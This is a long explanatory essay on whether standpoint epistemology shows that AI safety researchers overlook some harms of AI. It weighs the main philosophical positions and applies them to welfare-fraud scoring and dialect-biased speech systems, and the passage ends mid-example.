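# Standpoint Epistemology as an Argument About AI Risk Research Agendas

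## What is standpoint theory, and how is it applied to AI safety?

Standpoint theory is a family of views in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Its defenders hold that a person's social position (such as class, gender, race, nationality or disability) affects what that person can know, and that people whom a society marginalises can have advantages in understanding how it works. Feminist scholars developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s from an older Marxist idea about workers. It has since spread through the social sciences, and some critics of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, now draw on it or closely related views. They argue that people in the field are badly placed to notice some of the harms AI does, and that this weakens its research agenda.

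### From workers to women

Standpoint theory traces back to Hegel's story of a master and a slave. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* retells it, the slave gains self-consciousness by struggling against the master and by doing physical work that changes the world. Later thinkers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's position. Marx and Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, applied this idea to factory workers and owners. To an owner, hiring looks like an exchange of money for hours of work. The worker also experiences what this view leaves out, the hours in which labour produces more value than the wage covers.

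The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives several of the Marxist reasons for thinking that workers can understand capitalism better than owners do. Workers have a stake in the truth about whose interests capitalism serves. They are central to production and experience its relations firsthand. They also think about goods in terms of use, while owners think in terms of exchange, and Marxists considered use the more fundamental category. On this view, workers reach the standpoint of the proletariat only by becoming collectively conscious of their role in the system.

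The feminist version grew out of a puzzle about research. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, her presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, Wylie (2012) describes what feminists found as they examined one discipline after another from the late 1960s on. Anthropologists, for example, had explained human evolution by the demands of hunting, which they assumed was men's work. Ethnographers who studied women in foraging societies found that the plants and small game women brought back could make up as much as 70 percent of the group's diet. They also found that a small animal was recorded as "gathered" if a woman caught it and "hunted" if a man did.

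The earlier researchers had often been competent and, as far as anyone could tell, impartial. So why had they missed it, and why was it mostly women, and mostly feminists, who caught it? On the usual picture of science, political commitment spoils research, and here it seemed to have improved it. (The improvement had blind spots of its own. The first replacement theory, built around "woman the gatherer", fell to criticism from other feminists within about a decade.)

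In 1983, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended Marx's argument to the division of labour between the sexes. Women work for wages and also do most of the work of raising children and running a household, so every day they attend to needs that men can ignore. Hartsock added a psychoanalytic account of how boys and girls separate from their mothers, which Wylie judges too crude to be plausible. The sociologist Dorothy Smith was more interested in how to do research. She advised researchers to start with the people whose unseen work keeps a social setting running, ask what they understand, and use their categories before introducing the sociologist's. In one series of studies, she and Alison Griffith looked at how the school day depends on the lunches, tutoring and voluntary help that schools expect of mothers.

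The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about the "outsider within", such as a Black woman in a university, who is an insider by profession and an outsider by race and gender. Collins found that sociology's stock assumptions about "the family" and the causes of poverty did not match the working-class Black life she knew. To get by, someone in her position has to understand both the dominant group's norms and her own community's, while most of her colleagues need only the dominant group's. Comparing the two lets her see assumptions that her colleagues have never had reason to state.

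Critics of AI safety may find Donna Haraway's phrase the "god trick" most useful. She used it for presenting knowledge as an impartial, all-seeing view from nowhere. She argued that knowledge always comes from somewhere, and her term for this was "situated knowledges". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the standpoint theorists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts her with the feminist postmodernists, who think people move between many partial perspectives and have to answer for the ones they adopt. The disagreement matters in practice because someone can accuse a research field of the god trick, of speaking for "humanity" from one position within it, without claiming that people in other positions see better.

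Sandra Harding, the philosopher most closely associated with standpoint theory today, was an early advocate of it. She turned against it in 1986, calling it unstable, but by the early 1990s was defending a form of it again. She wrote that research that starts from women's lives gives "less partial and distorted accounts" of women's lives, men's lives and the whole social order. She called this ideal "strong objectivity", a research method in which researchers examine their own assumptions along with everything else.

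### What the theory claims

Suppose someone wants to know whether a workplace is sexist. Whom should they ask?

According to the *situated knowledge thesis*, what people know is partial and shaped by their social position and history. The man who chairs a weekly meeting may remember a friendly discussion, while a woman whose suggestion met silence until a male colleague repeated it will remember something else, without either of them lying. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) stresses that position affects both the evidence people encounter and the concepts, habits of attention and skills they have for making sense of it. In Terri Elliot's example, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one visitor approaches a building and sees an entrance, while a visitor in a wheelchair sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

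The *epistemic advantage thesis* goes further, claiming that marginalised people are, in some respects and on some subjects, better placed to know. Wylie calls this the inversion thesis because it treats social disadvantage as a source of advantage in knowing. In the workplace, the woman has evidence that the chairman lacks, and she has a reason to pay attention to it because her career depends on judging correctly what is going on in the meeting. This is an ordinary kind of claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody minds hearing that mechanics know better than drivers what is wrong with a car. The advantage is also limited by subject. A payroll clerk of either sex may know more about the firm's pay gap than the woman in the meeting does. And as the philosopher Uma Narayan observed, people can see the effects of their own oppression clearly without being able to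 explain its causes, often because the same oppression kept them out of education.

The *achievement thesis*, which people outside the field tend to miss, holds that a standpoint is a critical understanding of social relations that people work for, usually together, and that it does not come automatically with a social position. A woman thinking alone about why colleagues talk over her in meetings may well conclude that her manager is rude or that her ideas are weak. Wylie describes how, in the 1970s and 1980s, women compared experiences that each had thought were hers alone and were startled by how alike they were. They came up with terms such as "chilly climate" and "micro-inequities" for slights too small to complain about one at a time. Economists, sociologists and psychologists then looked for the same patterns with their own methods. They modelled pay differences while controlling for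 other factors and traced the points at which women left particular careers, and many of the patterns held up.

That history shows why standpoint theorists reject the automatic privilege thesis, the idea that being marginalised by itself makes a person know better. It also shows that claims that began in shared experience later went through ordinary tests and passed many of them. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that outsiders can come to share a standpoint, so a man could share this one if he does the reflecting and takes part in the group's inquiry.

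Standpoint theorists conclude from these theses that research, especially research on power, should begin from the lives of marginalised people. In the workplace, researchers would ask the women first, form hypotheses from what they report, and then check those hypotheses against promotion records and pay. Philosophers still disagree about how strong the theses are, and particularly about whether the man in the chair could find out the same things if he tried hard enough.

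### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities study how AI can hurt people, and they overlap less than a newcomer would expect.

AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody can contest. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces AI ethics to studies that found discrimination in face analysis, health care and search systems already in use. The field's best-known venue is the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety, in the narrow sense common today, is research on preventing harm from highly capable systems through misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse (such as someone getting its help with a biological weapon) or loss of human control.

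"Safety" also has a broader meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field. (This is Jacqueline Harding of Stanford University, not Sandra Harding, the standpoint theorist.) On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on biased hiring software counts. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems, and work on hiring software is at best related to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but talk and act according to the narrow one.

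Governments and companies have used both. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as part of making systems safe. By contrast, Silva and Oduro report that leading AI developers' published safety frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discriminatory harm. They name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

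Critics of AI safety's narrow scope need to explain why this division of labour does damage. If "AI safety" simply means the study of catastrophic risk, leaving out hiring software is no more an oversight than a cardiologist not studying kidneys. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which projects look worth funding and whom governments consult as experts. If officials asking about "safety" hear from only one community, the harms that the other community studies may drop out of policy, even though researchers are publishing on them. That is plausible, but it shifts the complaint from what AI safety researchers know to how much influence they have, and those claims need different evidence.

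*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community formed from the early 2000s on around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) and the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. The paper examines four places where the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, picks up *Superintelligence*, spends time on the forums and takes a job building language models, then realises that the community behind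 those decisions is shaping how companies and governments think about AI.

Money sped this up in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, which gave away part of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

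In July 2023 the disagreement between the two communities reached the journal *Science*. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* as governments were turning to AI safety for advice. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They also noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce and was planning a summit. With priorities being settled, Lazar and Nelson (2023) judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it, and Data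 & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* refers to the social, cultural and political realities that decide how well a system works and whom it affects.

Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford that November. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), it brought together AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. His case does not depend on standpoint theory. An engineer could want sociologists on the team because machines fail in ways that depend on their surroundings, without thinking that anyone's social position gives them an advantage. But standpoint theory was developed to answer the question in the title, on *whose* terms.

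### The argument, step by step

Some writers have explicitly applied standpoint theory to AI. Fazelpour and Fleisher use it to explain what can go wrong when developers use majority vote to settle disagreements among the people who label training data. If the task is to spot hate speech, the outvoted labellers may be the ones who know most about it. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) applies feminist theory to 75 interviews with technologists. Ethical claims gained some legitimacy when they were presented as scholarship, automated tools or numbers, but not when they rested on lived experience. Silva and Oduro draw on a related tradition, Sylvia Wynter's critique of how Western thought treats white, bourgeois man as representing all humans. They argue that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

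Those two papers and *Whose Safety?* are about different things (labelling, legitimacy, the scope of a field), but an argument about the research agenda can borrow from all of them. It runs like this:

1. Researchers' social positions affect which harms they notice.
2. AI safety researchers come from a narrow range of social positions.
3. So AI safety researchers leave some harms under-studied.
4. So the field should set its research agenda differently.

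The claim that social position affects what researchers notice is the situated knowledge thesis applied to researchers. Its implications depend on how strong it is. If position only makes researchers less likely to think of some harms, a good literature search might fix the problem, but if it puts some knowledge out of reach, no amount of reading will. The claim also needs a mechanism to explain how position could hide a harm from an intelligent, well-meaning researcher. One candidate is a missing concept, so it matters whether a harm can go unstudied because it has no name.

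The evidence that the field draws on a narrow range of social positions is less direct than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that shares ideas, funding and career routes, whereas standpoint theorists use "social position" to mean class, race, gender, nationality and so on. The two kinds of narrowness can occur separately, since a field could recruit from every continent and still share a single philosophy. The argument therefore needs evidence that the field is socially narrow and that this narrowness, rather than the shared philosophy, explains what it overlooks. One test is what happens to a research agenda when people from marginalised groups join.

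One can check whether some harms are under-studied without settling anything about researchers' social positions, by looking for the omissions the standpoint argument predicts in published AI safety research. Silva and Oduro have done some of this counting. The argument would also be much stronger if the people who first documented the harms of AI systems turned out to be close to those harms. But researchers may neglect a harm because they consider it less serious than others, rather than because they failed to notice it. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about risks that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had raised, he replied that he thought machines overtaking humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton had noticed the harm but ranked it lower, so a critic who wants to challenge his judgement on standpoint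 grounds has to claim that social position distorts how researchers weigh harms as well as which ones they see.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete standpoint theory has to specify, among other things, whose perspective has the advantage, on which subjects, on what grounds, and compared with whom. These are easy to specify for a sexist workplace, but for AI safety it is harder to say which subjects the advantage covers. A woman whom a fraud-detection program has wrongly flagged probably knows things about that program that its designers don't. It is much less clear that she has special knowledge of whether a future system would deceive the people overseeing it. Proponents therefore have to address whether some people can know more than others about a risk that threatens everyone.

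There are two objections to the reasoning as a whole. The first is that whether a worry is right should not depend on who holds it, so facts about AI safety researchers do not affect the strength of their arguments about catastrophe. The second is that tying knowledge to social position leads to relativism, which would leave nobody entitled to say that a harm really has been overlooked.

The last step, from neglected harms to a different agenda, needs a premise about values that the list leaves out. Every field neglects something, and a neglected harm deserves researchers' time only if it is serious enough, and open enough to research, to justify taking time from other work. The step also needs a remedy that would work. An AI safety research group could apply Sandra Harding's strong objectivity, which might change how it picks its questions without changing its membership. The field could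 also bring in people from marginalised groups, or let the public help decide what it studies. A person might accept that the field has neglected some harms and still doubt that any of these remedies would correct the neglect.

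## How strong is the claim that social position limits what researchers can know?

Someone who says that AI safety researchers "can't see" certain harms could mean anything from "it hasn't crossed their minds" to "they will never understand". Mounk, in *You Just Won't Understand!*, interviews the Oxford philosopher Rachel Fraser, who thinks that almost every claim in this area has a careful version that is plausible and a strong version that isn't, and that people in political arguments slip from one to the other. Applied to how AI safety researchers choose their problems, the versions run roughly from weak to strong:

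1. Social position influences which questions occur to people (the situated knowledge thesis). Researchers whose rent has never depended on a computer's verdict will be slower to ask what happens when the verdict is wrong.
2. Marginalised people tend to have an advantage on some subjects (the epistemic advantage thesis). On those subjects they will, on average, suggest better research problems than equally able people who are not marginalised.
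3. Only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint. Other researchers can collect facts about a harm, but they cannot reach the critical understanding that makes sense of those facts.
4. Socially dominant researchers cannot know certain harms (the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis). However hard they try, some important problems will stay off their agenda.
5. Being marginalised by itself makes a person know better (the automatic privilege thesis). Anyone from an affected group will choose better problems, without studying or discussing anything.

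### Tilton's argument

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that in rejecting automatic privilege many standpoint theorists have implicitly committed themselves to another bad idea, the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. On this thesis, dominant people face strong, substantive limits on what they can know about oppression they do not experience. "Strong" means that they cannot escape the limits, and "substantive" means that what they miss is important. (This is a different mistake from automatic privilege. One is the idea that *all* marginalised people know better, the other that *only* they can, and a person could believe either without the other.)

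Tilton's example of someone who accepts the thesis is the philosopher Kate Manne. Her book *Down Girl* sets out to explain how misogyny keeps women in general in their place, but it concentrates on straight, white, cisgender women. She explained that, given her privileged position, she would "inevitably" make a mess of writing about other women.

Few standpoint theorists say outright that dominant people are stuck like this. But Tilton shows that it follows from two premises, and each has support in the literature:

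- Only people who occupy a marginalised social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
- People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

The first premise is that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for epistemic privilege. Sharon Crasnow stated it plainly in 2008, and Phoebe Friesen and Jordan Goldstein agree. Hartsock wrote that people in some positions cannot see the real relations between people, however good their intentions. Collins described the "angle of vision" that grows out of Black women's shared experience as "unavailable to others", although in the same book she called it separatist to hold that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought. Sandra Harding rejected the premise, but Tilton points out that she also wrote as if having a feminist standpoint meant seeing things from a woman's perspective, which would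 exclude men. The premise is appealing because it lets a theorist treat marginalisation as essential to epistemic privilege without claiming that it is enough.

The second premise is less controversial. It combines two ideas, that a standpoint reveals things that matter and that people cannot learn them any other way. Tilton cites Wylie and Collins, among others, for the first idea. For the second she cites Harding, who held that "maximally critical assessments" are possible only from marginalised standpoints.

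Together the premises imply that dominant people are bound to be ignorant, a conclusion Tilton considers both false and harmful. Nobody chooses their social position, so if position makes ignorance inevitable, nobody is to blame for being ignorant. That fits badly with the work of Charles Mills, who described "white ignorance" as something people actively maintain because it suits them, and said some white people overcome it. The conclusion would also leave all the research on an injustice to the people who suffer it.

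Her counterexample compares two white feminists. In *Against Our Will* (1975), Susan Brownmiller argued that rape is a means of social control and not just random violence. The book was groundbreaking, but it drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Angela Davis criticised Brownmiller for this and pointed out that the myth accompanies another, that Black women are promiscuous, which makes their reports of assault easier to dismiss. If being white made ignorance of this inevitable, no white woman could have noticed it, but Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had done so by 1972. She called the two myths twins and wrote that both served to excuse the exploitation of Black men and women.

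Lerner's example alone is enough to refute a claim about what white people *cannot* know, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have worked it out alone. In the passage Tilton quotes, which comes from a documentary history of Black women, Lerner adds that Black women saw the connection very clearly and were early in the fight against lynching. So she had probably learned it from people who already knew. That matters a great deal for problem selection, because researchers in a field could be able to understand a harm once somebody describes it to them and still never think of it themselves. Tilton allows for this, since she thinks a member of a dominant group could in principle be the first to develop a marginalised standpoint, but that this is unlikely.

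The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up or weaken a premise. One option is to say that what marginalised people alone can know is real but modest. Quill Kukla gives examples of such knowledge: city dwellers are at ease darting through crowds, and disabled people know from experience how a building's design gets in their way. Tilton replies that people pick up such knowledge just by living a certain life, whereas a standpoint is supposed to take work. Another option is to say that anybody can reach the same critical understanding, but that it counts as a standpoint only when a marginalised person reaches it, which makes the word an arbitrary label.

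Tilton prefers to drop the premise that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint. Social position gives a person only a perspective, while a standpoint takes work. Men can do the work needed to achieve a feminist standpoint, and white people can do the work needed to achieve a Black feminist one. Marginalised people still have an advantage, because they have better evidence and stronger reasons to use it.

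Tilton also thinks standpoints come in degrees. A person develops one further by reading what marginalised people have written about oppression, questioning stereotypes about them and talking with them. She takes seriously Mariana Ortega's warning about "loving, knowing ignorance", the condition of white feminists who read and cite women of colour and mean well, but understand much less than they think they do. An AI company that has held one workshop with affected communities has reason to worry about the same thing. Tilton offers no test for who has achieved a standpoint, and she adds that it is just as hard to tell with marginalised people.

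### Jane and Chloe

The philosopher Lidal Dror reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguishes a weak claim, that oppressed people *tend* to know more about how their oppression works, from a strong claim, that they know more because of their social position itself, even when everything else is equal. He tests the strong claim with a thought experiment, which Larson (2026) retells in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* Jane, a white social scientist and activist, is an expert on the history and present conditions of Black Americans and has read their autobiographies and letters. Her colleague Chloe is Black and is Jane's equal in all of this, but only Chloe knows what it feels like to be oppressed as a Black person. Dror thinks this does not give Chloe a better understanding of how racism operates in the United States, because he finds it implausible that changing only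 Jane's social position would improve hers.

Dror thinks oppressed people do have an advantage in understanding oppression, but that it is mostly contingent. They usually have more of the relevant experience and more motivation to make sense of it, but other people can get evidence and motivation too. He allows one exception, for claims whose truth depends partly on how the oppressed person feels. If the question is whether a remark humiliated Chloe, her experience is part of what makes the answer true. He thinks the vast majority of claims about oppression are not like this, because they are about how people and institutions treat others.

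Larson builds on the case to argue that allies can achieve standpoints if they understand the oppression critically and really talk with and listen to the people who suffer it. But Larson also grants that if Jane and Chloe drew up competing plans for improving Black Americans' lives, Chloe's experience might be relevant to judging them. This concession matters here because a research agenda is also a plan.

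Jane is an odd example to base an argument on, because she has already done years of work that hardly anyone does. Using her is reasonable when the question is what people can know in principle. But the typical machine-learning researcher is very different from her and may not know most of what she has read.

The strong claim still has defenders. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, argue that some knowledge of oppression is wholly emotional, so people who have not lived through oppression cannot fully have that knowledge. They begin with Dror's exception, which they think is much larger than he allows. European Union law, for example, counts sexual behaviour as harassment only if it is intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive, which depends partly on how people experience it. Harassment also takes endless forms with no outward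 feature in common. Women who have lived with it recognise the pattern as a whole, whereas a man who has learned about it from what women tell him has, in effect, a checklist, and there will always be new cases that aren't on it.

They also mention the writer Julia Serano, a trans woman. Before her transition she knew that women faced discrimination, but she assumed that men who harassed women were just crudely expressing sexual interest. She stopped believing this once men treated her as a woman. Her case poses a difficulty for Dror, because she seems to have been wrong about what the men were doing as well as about how it felt. But she had not done Jane's reading, so her case cannot show that she would still have been mistaken if she had.

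Walter and Mossner's best argument is that outsiders depend on what others tell them. Jane could in principle work out mathematics for herself if mathematicians stopped sharing what they know, but she could not learn about Black people's experience if they stopped telling her about it. This seems right, but it shows less than Walter and Mossner want, because the knowledge stays within reach as long as people are willing to talk. A neurologist who has never had a migraine depends on patients' descriptions in the same way, and she can still diagnose migraine in a new patient. Needing testimony does limit what a researcher can find out alone, and it burdens the people who have to keep explaining. Walter and Mossner answer that the outsider's understanding will always be slower, more prone to error and incomplete. They may be right, but researchers could measure how incomplete it is in a given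 case.

Fraser discusses the "Nordic model", under which a country makes it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it. Many feminists like the policy because it seems to spare the sellers. Juno Mac and Molly Smith, two sex workers who wrote a book about it, objected that when there are fewer clients, sex workers cannot afford to turn away the ones who look dangerous. According to Fraser, feminists outside the trade kept missing this because they lacked experience of sex work. Yet the objection rests on supply, demand and bargaining power, and Fraser could follow it without that experience.

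### Training or a vote?

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares the standpoint that outsiders might achieve to expertise. Epistemologists call two people peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally competent at reasoning about it. Two friends who have split restaurant bills for years, and have been right equally often, are peers about tonight's total. If one of them has drunk too much wine or has not looked at the bill, the other has an advantage. Toole argues that marginalised people can have the same kind of advantage on questions about oppression.

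She reserves the word *privilege* for what comes with a standpoint, and she thinks people gain it through consciousness-raising, in which they compare experiences, as women did when they arrived at terms such as "chilly climate". This works like medical training, which lets a doctor see high blood pressure in a file where the patient sees panic attacks. On this account, marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for some advantages. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for privilege, which anyone can gain through consciousness-raising.

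The comparison with doctors is a little generous to consciousness-raising, because a doctor's judgment can soon be checked with a blood-pressure cuff and consciousness-raising has no similarly quick test. Toole, like Tilton, doesn't explain how to identify who has achieved a standpoint.

Liam Kofi Bright worries about who gets to decide whether a group has achieved a standpoint. If a standpoint has to be achieved, a theorist who dislikes what marginalised people think can say that they have not achieved theirs yet. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich 2025) quotes Bright's complaint that achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Bright would drop the requirement that a standpoint be achieved. He proposes that a group's standpoint on a question is whatever would win a hypothetical majority vote among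 the people who are marginalised and affected.

In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), Bright's case for trusting the vote relies partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such people, it will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Bright argues that real conditions of oppression often meet the theorem's requirements.

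But if each person has only a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority vote of 101 people will be right about 16 percent of the time. Milanovich's first objection applies here, although they do not put it in these terms. Misinformation, nationalist rhetoric and advertising reach marginalised people as they reach everyone else, and people can also absorb a society's contempt for their own group. Any of these could lower group members' chances of being right below 50 percent, or lead them all into the same mistake, so that their votes are no longer independent. On Bright's account, the mistake would then become the group's standpoint, and a leader whose job is to represent the group could not challenge it.

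Milanovich's second objection is that a tally of beliefs leaves out how people came to hold them, and working that out was the point of having a standpoint. They borrow an example from Toole. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and attends a high-rise college in Manhattan, where she has to wait for lifts and for somebody to open doors that have no automatic button. On an accessibility survey she explains what needs fixing, while her classmate Janie, who can take the stairs, answers that things seem fine. Elsabeth has an advantage over Janie, but for Milanovich she doesn't yet have a standpoint. She would develop one by working out with others why the college is like this and whom else it fails, such as trans students who also need a safe bathroom. (Positions can shift as well. An assistant who went everywhere with Elsabeth would run into the same doors and gradually come to know much of what she knows.)

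On this view, a standpoint is a political analysis of social positions, and people keep revising it. It fails if it doesn't fit the experience of the group's members. That is a good answer to Bright in theory, but somebody still has to decide whether the members' disagreement counts against the analysis or is another effect of bad ideology. Milanovich admits that the theory alone cannot stop people from using it to exclude others.

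An AI safety group would choose different projects depending on whether it followed Bright or Milanovich. On Bright's account, it would survey the people affected by a system to find out what most of them consider its worst effects. On Milanovich's, it would work with fewer of them for much longer to understand how those effects come about. A sensible group might still do the survey to check that analysis.

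### A fraud-detection program

Suppose a city uses a machine-learning program to look for welfare fraud. The program gives each claimant a risk score, and the city freezes payments to claimants with high scores while it investigates. An AI safety group whose members have never claimed benefits wants to study what could go wrong.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Position influences which questions occur to people | Given the same documents, the group and an equally trained team of former claimants will list different worries. The former claimants will think sooner of rent missed during a freeze, or of people who stop claiming out of fear. | The two lists look alike. |
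| Marginalised people tend to have an advantage | More of the former claimants' suspicions will hold up against the city's records, at least where they concern how the program affects people. | The group's suspicions hold up just as often. |
| Only marginalised people can achieve the standpoint | No outsider will understand how the program fits into the city's treatment of poor people, even after years of working with claimants. | One outsider who does. |
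| Dominant researchers cannot know certain harms | Outsiders who have heard everything the claimants can tell them will still miss serious harms when a second city brings in a different program. | The outsiders spot the harms in the second city as reliably as claimants do. |
| Being marginalised by itself gives knowledge | Any claimant can say what is wrong with the program. | A claimant who has no idea that the program exists. |

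The last claim is fairly obvious without a study. For example, a claimant might get a letter that mentions a review but not software, and conclude that she filled in a form incorrectly.

The table includes a second city because of Walter and Mossner's checklist. Outsiders who repeated what claimants had said about the first program would show only that they had listened. The second city tests whether they can recognise a harm that nobody has described to them. They would probably do worse than claimants but much better than researchers who had never asked claimants about harms. That result would support the claim that claimants have an advantage, but not the claim that outsiders cannot recognise such harms.

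The claim that only marginalised people can achieve the standpoint is harder to test. Whenever an outsider seems to have achieved it, a defender can reply that the outsider hasn't really done so. Defenders could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as evidence that an outsider had achieved it, such as correctly predicting whom a new version of the program will wrongly flag. Otherwise the claim can't be refuted, but only because nothing would count as evidence against it.

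The strength of the advantage claim depends largely on the subject. Having had their payments frozen does not help people see that the city has confirmed too few cases of fraud to estimate the program's error rate. Tilton follows Wylie in treating which subjects the advantage covers as an empirical question, and she declines to answer it in advance.

### Whom to hire and how to work

If social position only influences which questions researchers think of, the group has a reason to hire people from varied positions, but no particular reason to favour marginalised people. A retired fraud investigator would also think of questions that the others hadn't. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, treats diversity and advantage as two separate theories of why including more women and other subordinated people might benefit science, though people often conflate them.

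The advantage claim favours marginalised people, but only as a tendency. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) explains that the advantage comes from people's experiences, their incentives and whom they know, and that social position is a proxy for these. If two people belong to the same racial minority but only one has suffered discrimination, that person is the better one to ask about oppression. By the same reasoning, the group studying the fraud program should look for people who have had their payments frozen, not simply for people in the right demographic category.

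The team might not have to hire claimants. It could learn much of what they know, at a lower cost, by interviewing them before it settled on its questions. But a colleague is better placed to tell the researchers that they are asking the wrong questions, because a person who comes in for an hour mostly answers the ones they ask. Still, if Tilton and Toole are right that outsiders can achieve a standpoint, the researchers would mainly need to change what they read, whom they talk to and for how long.

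Only the stronger claims make it necessary to hire marginalised people. If only they could achieve the standpoint, or if researchers from dominant groups could not know about certain harms, no change of method would make up for a team without marginalised members. If marginalisation by itself gave people knowledge, hiring them would be enough.

Stronger versions of the claim have fewer serious defenders. Nearly everyone in the debate, including Dror, accepts that social position influences what people notice and that marginalised people tend to have an advantage on some subjects. Crasnow, Friesen and Goldstein hold that only marginalised people can achieve the standpoint, and Tilton reads Hartsock and Collins as holding the same view. Toole suspects that Crasnow has confused the advantages of a social position with those of a standpoint. Walter and Mossner argue that dominant people have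 only limited access to knowledge of some harms, where that knowledge depends on feeling. Standpoint theorists reject the idea that a social position automatically gives people better knowledge, although Fraser thinks that versions of the theory cruder than the academic one shape much political talk.

Critics of AI safety can make their case with the weaker claims. To explain why the field under-studies some harms, they need to show only that certain problems seldom occur to its researchers, not that those researchers could never understand them. The weaker claims also leave the researchers more open to blame. Nobody can be blamed for failing to know what they were incapable of knowing, but if Dror and Tilton are right, AI safety researchers could have learned about these problems by asking.

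## How could a researcher's social position hide a harm from view?

Suppose a team builds dictation software that works well for its members but badly for speakers of a dialect none of them speaks. Even the weaker claims about social position imply that the team will be slow to find out, but they don't explain why. The explanation matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Jeong observes that feminist arguments for bringing more women and subordinated people into science rely on some causal mechanism, often without spelling it out. There are at least four candidates: differences in evidence, incentives, concepts and networks.

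### Who meets the failure, and who gains from finding it

The simplest explanation is that a system can fail other people while working for the researcher. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of dialects that speech systems tend to handle badly, including African American speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. Most felt they had to keep adjusting to get basic functions to work. They repeated themselves, over-pronounced words or switched to a more standard dialect. Liang and Wassink argue that developers and others for whom the software "just works" don't see this effort. The company's data may not show it either, because the log records a success when a user switches dialect before speaking.

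The survey has a similar gap, since it included only regular users of voice technology. It missed people who had given up, and there may be many of them. Liang and Wassink cite an earlier finding that about 76 percent of people who consider the effort and worry excessive never go back to voice assistants. Still, this kind of ignorance is easy to correct, because a developer who never meets the failure in daily life can find it by playing the system recordings of people who do.

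But the developer has to want to look for the fault. A dialect speaker who finds it may get a phone that understands him, while the developer gets extra work and perhaps a late launch. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) argues more broadly that profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on restraint. Incentives don't follow social position very closely, though. A rival company that wants dialect speakers as customers gains from finding the fault, whatever dialect its staff speak. Having a reason to look for a harm also doesn't ensure that someone will judge it accurately. Someone who has suffered from a fault may notice it sooner than others and also overrate its severity.

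### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected value never have a reason to refuse free information. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* (Kinney and Bright, 2021) shows that risk-averse people sometimes have one. It adds that this could keep members of elite groups ignorant of their advantages even if they feel no guilt or hostility.

In their example, John, who is white, needs to take a train. A ticket costs $50. He could travel free on his roommate's pass, but an inspector who looks at it closely will fine him $250. He can also find out for free whether inspectors are lenient with white passengers.

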